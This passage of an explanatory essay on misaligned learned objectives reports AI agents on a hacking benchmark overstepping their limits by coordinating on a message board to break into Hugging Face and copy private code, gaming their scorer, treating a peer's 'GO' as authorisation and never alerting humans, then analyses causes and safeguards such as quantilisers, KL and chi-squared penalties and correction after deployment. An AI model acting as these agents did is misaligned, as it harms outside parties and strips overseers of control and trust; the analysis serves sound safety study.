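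The agents often acted against their own chances of success. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own task, to learn something useful to the other agents. Other agents pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget left worried about giving it up, but agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were already poor.

Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside the task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing. A few refused. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. Across the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, and none in which it did.

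The investigators list serious reasons for caution. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Cotra later wrote that investigators had "still only scratched the surface of what these agents did and why" (Defense One, 2026).

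### What training had rewarded

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI investigated the model's training and found that the model had previously earned rewards for similar conduct. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the training themselves.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test only from the outside. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

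Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during training. OpenAI thinks this behaviour began in tasks where it had deliberately trained agents to work together, then spread to tasks where the model was supposed to work alone.

The agents' tendency to probe and look for partners came at least partly from training, while their plan to attack Hugging Face developed at runtime. Nothing in the original prompt encouraged any of this, but the message board worked much like a prompt for agents that arrived later. In an example from OpenAI, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

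The board also let learning at runtime carry over between tasks, which never happened in the bandit-playing networks. An agent's discoveries outlasted its run, and agents working on other tasks could use them immediately. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with a very long run.

### Four explanations

The agents' behaviour is at least consistent with a learned objective such as "get a pass from the scorer". This would explain why so many of them kept thinking about a scorer after they had found the flag, and Højmark and colleagues' experiments show that reinforcement learning can increase a model's sensitivity to what graders reward. The volunteers are harder to explain this way, because an agent whose only objective was its own score shouldn't give that score up for the others. Some believed they had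 already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but that alone gave them no reason to make the sacrifice. Either the objective was broader than an agent's own score, or the agents had several learned habits, one of which was to help other agents.

Another explanation is that the agents were faithfully pursuing a badly set task. Fortune wrote in July that the AI was just completing a task. The instructions are evidence against this, because they ruled out other methods and the agents discussed that rule at length. The scoring is a more plausible flaw. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. An agent therefore lost nothing by trying to cheat, and Financiarul reports that Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour. But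 the scoring could only encourage cheating in a system that gives some weight to the score.

The agents might also have been imitating people. Language models are first trained to predict human writing, which includes many stories about hackers, loyal teammates and students who cheat in exams. Much of the message board reads like such a story. Agents congratulated each other, kept promises under pressure and asked whether a volunteer accepted "permadeath", a term from video games. An agent that joined late had in its context a long record of other agents taking part, and a text predictor would continue in the same way. The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues gives this explanation some support. If permission to cheat prevents the wider misbehaviour, then that misbehaviour depends partly on what cheating implies about the character the model is playing. Simple imitation doesn't explain why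 probing increased during reinforcement learning, although the rewards may have strengthened one human pattern at the expense of others.

OpenAI emphasises the test conditions and calls the incident an outlier. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. In later experiments that OpenAI describes as preliminary, it repeated such tests with the instructions and software that its customers get, and attempts to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of their former rate.

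These figures show that conditions strongly affected whether agents misbehaved. They don't show what the agents were disposed to do, since a bad disposition may also need the right conditions to appear. AISI's models cheated in tests that were mostly sound. It is also unclear how much of an outlier the incident was. California has sued OpenAI, and according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News, the state alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public.

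The four explanations are compatible, and the most likely account uses more than one. Training rewarded probing and collaboration, impossible tasks gave agents a reason to do both, and whatever worked spread through the board. It is much less certain that this behaviour came from a stable objective that the model would carry into other situations. The agents' reasoning can't settle that question. AISI found that models often cheat without writing anything about it, and *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose tangled reasoning about reward "permits nearly any interpretation".

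Changing one condition at a time would be more informative:

| Change | If the behaviour changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Alter what the agent believes the scorer rewards, with the same instructions | It is pursuing the score | It is following the instructions, or a habit |
| Use only solvable tasks, and give credit for stopping honestly | Faulty conditions prompted the cheating | The tendency doesn't depend on those faults |
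| Test the model as it was before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning added or strengthened the tendency | The tendency came from human text or other early training |
| Settle the agent's own score, then let it continue | It was working for its own score | It has a wider objective, or is imitating a teammate |

No single row is decisive. In the second row, for example, an agent that pursues its score would also stop cheating if honest work scored just as well. A learned objective would become the best explanation if the same aim predicted the agent's choices across all four changes, and across tasks that have nothing in common except being scored.

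Højmark and colleagues have already made the first change, on versions of o3. Nobody outside OpenAI can make any of these changes on the model that led the attack. OpenAI has quarantined that model's weights, and told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't query the model either.

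## What limits the damage

The attack on Hugging Face ended because many of the agents stopped running and the company locked out the rest, even though nobody had changed what the agents were trying to do. A system's abilities, its surroundings and the people in charge of it limit how much harm a wrong objective can cause, so any of them can prevent an extreme outcome.

### Small systems and short tasks

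A system with little computing power can compare only a few plans. In the earlier example, where one plan in 10,000 was harmful, a system that looked at ten plans had a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful one. But limiting computing power doesn't change the system's objective, and the protection disappears when the system runs on a faster computer or for longer.

Better predictions can make a system with the wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a planner with one learned part that predicts where actions lead and another that scores the results. If the planner fails in new conditions because its predictions are poor, improving them helps, but if its scoring is biased, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. An engineer who can't tell which part is at fault might make things worse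 by improving the predictions, even though this usually helps.

The dust-scattering robot can't do much damage because it can only sweep and scatter dust. But the number of actions is a poor guide to the possible damage. A language model that can type commands has only one kind of action, but it can use that to do almost anything the computer can do.

Short tasks remove much of the incentive to gain resources. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and can spend k steps taking over a second machine that doubles its rate. In a task of T steps, it earns T points if it works the whole time and 2(T − k) if it takes over the machine first, so the takeover earns more only when T is greater than 2k. If k is 50, the takeover loses 40 points in a 60-step task but gains 900 in a 1,000-step task. Tools weaken this limit by making k smaller. If the agent finds working credentials on the internet,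 as one did in July 2026, the takeover might need only five steps, which would make it worthwhile in any task longer than ten.

Lasting memory can turn many short tasks into one long one. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a network that saves intermediate results has more time for a complex computation, because it doesn't have to finish before its next output. In 2019 they called a network that stores information across episodes "completely hypothetical". Agents can now get much the same effect by leaving files and messages for later runs, as the ExploitGym agents did.

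An objective can also be limited. A robot whose goal is ten clean floors by the evening gains nothing from an eleventh. But if it isn't sure the floors will stay clean, it could keep raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond, for instance by locking out people with muddy shoes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier result that any behaviour that makes the highest long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent, including threats from people.

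A robot content with 99% would have no need to lock the doors. Agents that aim only for a good enough result are called satisficers. A well-known objection to relying on them is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). A modest objective therefore removes the need for extreme actions but doesn't rule them out.

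Designers also choose only the base objective. They can restrict it to the present task and cap the score once the result is good enough, but the learned objective may have neither limit. For example, training that rewarded only clean floors could have produced the robot that counts sweeps.

### Making learned optimisers less likely

Hubinger and colleagues suggested restricting the tasks that each system trains on. Developers could build many narrow services that together do the work of one general system. In their toy model, this lowers N, the number of kinds of situation, which reduces the advantage of search.

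A narrow task can still favour search if it involves people. People plan, so a system that predicts them well may need to be able to reason about plans, and it could use that ability to make its own. Hubinger and colleagues note that this may apply to any task whose training data come from people. Language models learn from human writing first, so restricting their later tasks may come too late. Narrow services would also have to stay competitive with general agents, which customers can use for almost any job.

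Another suggestion is for engineers to write a strong planning procedure and have the network learn only to predict the base objective. This removes some of the benefit of learning a second search. It also makes training select for accurate predictions, even where a wrong one would have led to good behaviour. Ordinary training, by contrast, would keep the robot that cleans because of a false belief about dirt, since its behaviour scores well.

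However, accurate predictions in training don't determine what the network will predict elsewhere. In the red-door maze, "reward comes from doors" and "reward comes from red things" make the same predictions, and a built-in planner that relied on the second would head for the red objects. The best-of-n experiments had a built-in search and an objective that engineers chose, and the replies still got worse. A network can also learn its own search despite having a built-in one. Leela Chess Zero has a hand-written search, but its network still learned to look ahead.

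Designers could penalise the system for computation at runtime, which favours ready-made responses over search. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a learned optimiser.

They also call this penalty "a double-edged sword". Pursuing a proxy takes less computation than pursuing the intended goal, so a penalty too small to eliminate search may still eliminate searchers that pursue the intended goal.

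Invented figures for three cleaning robots show how subtracting a penalty for each unit of computation can limit the damage. One robot works out what its owner would want, another searches for ways to fill its bag, and the third follows fixed rules.

| Robot | Score in training | Units of computation | Net, no penalty | Net, penalty 0.001 | Net, penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the owner's wishes | 0.95 | 100 | **0.95** | 0.85 | −1.05 |
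| Maximises dust in the bag | 0.92 | 10 | 0.92 | **0.91** | 0.72 |
| Follows fixed rules | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.799 | **0.78** |

With no penalty, training favours the robot that models the owner. Any penalty between about 0.0003 and 0.013 favours the dust maximiser, the robot most likely to dig up the plant. Only a heavier penalty eliminates search, and it lowers the training score by more than a tenth. Developers of reasoning models have been doing the opposite, training models to use more computation before they answer.

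### Quantilisation

Designers might limit how far a system searches. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed doing this with a quantiliser. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only from actions the person might take.

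Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. The actions in the top fraction had a total probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantiliser multiplies each by 1/q, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. (If an action falls on the boundary, it gets whatever is left over, which is never more than this.) So for every action

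Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the cost of an action, where costs are never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantiliser's expected damage is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution's expected damage is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected damage is at most 0.1.

The bound can't be any tighter. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a disaster that does 1 unit of harm, the rest do none, and every disaster scores in the top 1%. Disasters then make up a tenth of the top 1%, so the quantiliser picks one 10% of the time. If a disaster has the highest score, a maximiser picks it every time.

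The designers don't have to know what the harm is, as long as they can trust that the distribution rarely causes it. This helps when the objective is wrong, because the harm is then usually something nobody thought to measure. If professional cleaners vacuum a flowerpot once in 10,000 jobs, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 100, however much dust it would collect. The same reasoning partly answers the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. MIRI notes that a quantiliser would avoid this if handing the work to a maximiser is very unusual under the trusted distribution.

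The guarantee weakens quickly if the trusted distribution isn't very safe. If its expected cost is 0.05, the bound at q = 0.01 is 5. When the cost is the probability of a disaster, that bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Repeated choices are a worse problem. Suppose the choices are independent, and each has a 0.1% chance of disaster under the trusted distribution and a 10% chance under the quantiliser.

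| Number of choices | Chance of disaster, trusted distribution | Chance of disaster, quantiliser in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

Each choice can make an action 100 times as likely, so 50 choices can make a particular sequence of actions 100⁵⁰ times as likely. To keep the whole sequence at most ten times as risky as the trusted distribution, a designer would have to set q to about 0.955 at every step. The system would then discard only the worst 4.5% of actions each time, so it would barely optimise, and the bound on the chance of disaster would still be 49%. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

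In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) found that quantilisers have the best guarantee if an action can be much worse than its score indicates but not much better, and if people's demonstrations avoid most of what the score leaves out. If actions can be better or worse than their scores without limit, only plain imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was scored on how far it leaned forwards, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers outperformed the reinforcement learner on all three tasks, but they clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory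 gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilisers learned from recorded games instead of the true distribution, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four games.

A quantiliser is a selection procedure that engineers write, and a network that has learned to maximise something does not follow that procedure just because its designers would prefer it to. They could wrap a quantiliser around the network, but if the network also supplies the "trusted" distribution, someone must first establish that the network is safe.

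### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers more often use a softer version of the same idea, subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy, usually measured by KL divergence. The earlier result on heavy-tailed errors shows that optimisation under such a penalty may bring no benefit. Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty may also fail to prevent harm.

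A KL penalty discourages behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy does something with probability p, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the reference. For something the reference does once in 22,000 times, that is about 10 nats. A KL limit of 10 nats is therefore enough to make the behaviour certain, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely. The penalty looks safe because the divergence is infinite for any policy that does something the reference never does.

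In practice the reference policy is often a model trained to imitate people. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a good imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions no person would take. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the imitator but an infinite one from the people. Cohen and colleagues show that an ideal imitator would be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour, and maximising reward is simple to describe. Once something unprecedented happens, there is a nearly optimal policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is bounded by the length of a short program, however safe the people were. More training data barely help, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

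This theory concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues tried something similar with a language model, Mixtral. It played a teacher in conversation with a student played by the original Mixtral. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as judged by another model. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

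With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget at the start. After several silent turns, the original model assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs.

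When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the teacher was silent at least as often, and more often when the budget was 20 nats. A penalty that looks strict per word can therefore be loose over a long task. A silent teacher is a mild failure, though, and the result comes from a few training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because its agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

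One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers every model of the person that still fits the evidence and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the chance that the person would do something is 0.3, 0.2 and 0 under three models, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. With high probability, any policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, so nobody has tested it. It also needs a person available to answer, although in theory the requests become rarer over time.

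Most penalties compare actions, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that small changes in action can add up to a very different state of the world. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalised differences in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

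They also replaced KL with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is much harsher on rare behaviour. If the reference does something once in 1,000 times and the new policy always does it, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is 999. With χ² they could prove a minimum for the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

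true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, a χ² divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 1. A divergence of 16 guarantees only that any loss is at most 0.5.

Their results on three simulated tasks are below. Each task has its own units, and higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
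| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse, and the χ² penalty allows real improvement. But the figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers use a proxy because they can't measure the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising states makes no difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expected it to matter once developers trained agents to use tools over many turns.

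A more basic limitation of both kinds of penalty, for a learned optimiser, is that they apply only during training. In mazes with red doors, a learned policy that always goes to something red behaves identically to a reference policy that always goes to the door, so the penalty is zero. The penalty also has no effect after training, when the weights are fixed and the doors are blue.

### Finding the exceptions

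More varied training can separate objectives that a penalty can't, as it did in CoinRun and in the 2025 experiments with high-regret levels. Further training may also help. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system needs less machinery to pursue a proxy than to pursue the base objective, because it doesn't have to model how the two are related. Gradient descent improves one piece at a time, so systems might become competent at proxies before they become robustly aligned, if they ever do. Stopping training early would then tend to leave the system pursuing a proxy.

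Someone still has to find the exceptions. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a lower limit on the work involved when there are K separate kinds of bad output to discover. After n labelled examples, the expected number of kinds that nobody has labelled is at least

K × (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

even if every example is a bad one. With 1,000 kinds, 1,000 examples leave about 368 undiscovered, 5,000 leave about seven, and 7,000 leave about one. If only one example in 100 is bad, testers need roughly 100 times as many. The formula treats each kind as separate, and a model that learned from one bad output to avoid similar ones would need fewer. But the last few kinds take far more effort than the first few, and a searching system needs only one that testers missed.

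### Correction after deployment

People can notice a failure and retrain the system, so engineers don't ordinarily need to find every fault in advance. Most of the failures described so far would be corrected this way, because somebody would see the dead plant or the agent jumping against a wall.

However, retraining may not remove the old objective. In the 2026 experiments on goal generalisation, retrained agents kept some preference for features of their first target. Ngo and colleagues add that supervisors penalise only the misbehaviour they catch. When a system appears to stop misbehaving, supervisors may find it hard to tell whether it has improved or has learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Ngo and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

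Other corrections have worked better. Giving models permission to cheat during training limited the wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had observed. OpenAI changed its agents' instructions and software, which prevented most of their attempts to break into outside systems in preliminary tests, but this result is not evidence that the agents' objectives changed.

Correction prevents irreversible harm only if detection and response are both complete before the harm becomes irreversible. Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents two days after the break-in. That was soon enough to regain control of the servers but too late to protect its private code, which the agents had already copied.

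That loss was small, but the same delay could have done much more damage with a faster process. If a fault starts in one machine and the number affected doubles every day, 32 machines are affected after five days and 1,024 after ten. People also can't rely on the agents to shorten the delay. Investigators found no agent that had alerted a human to the attack, and a deceptively aligned agent would try to conceal the problem.

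Even quick retraining helps only if the world can recover. The tree-chopping agent learned restraint only because new trees occasionally grew on the bare grid, so it could try again. Where no trees could grow, it could no longer learn restraint.
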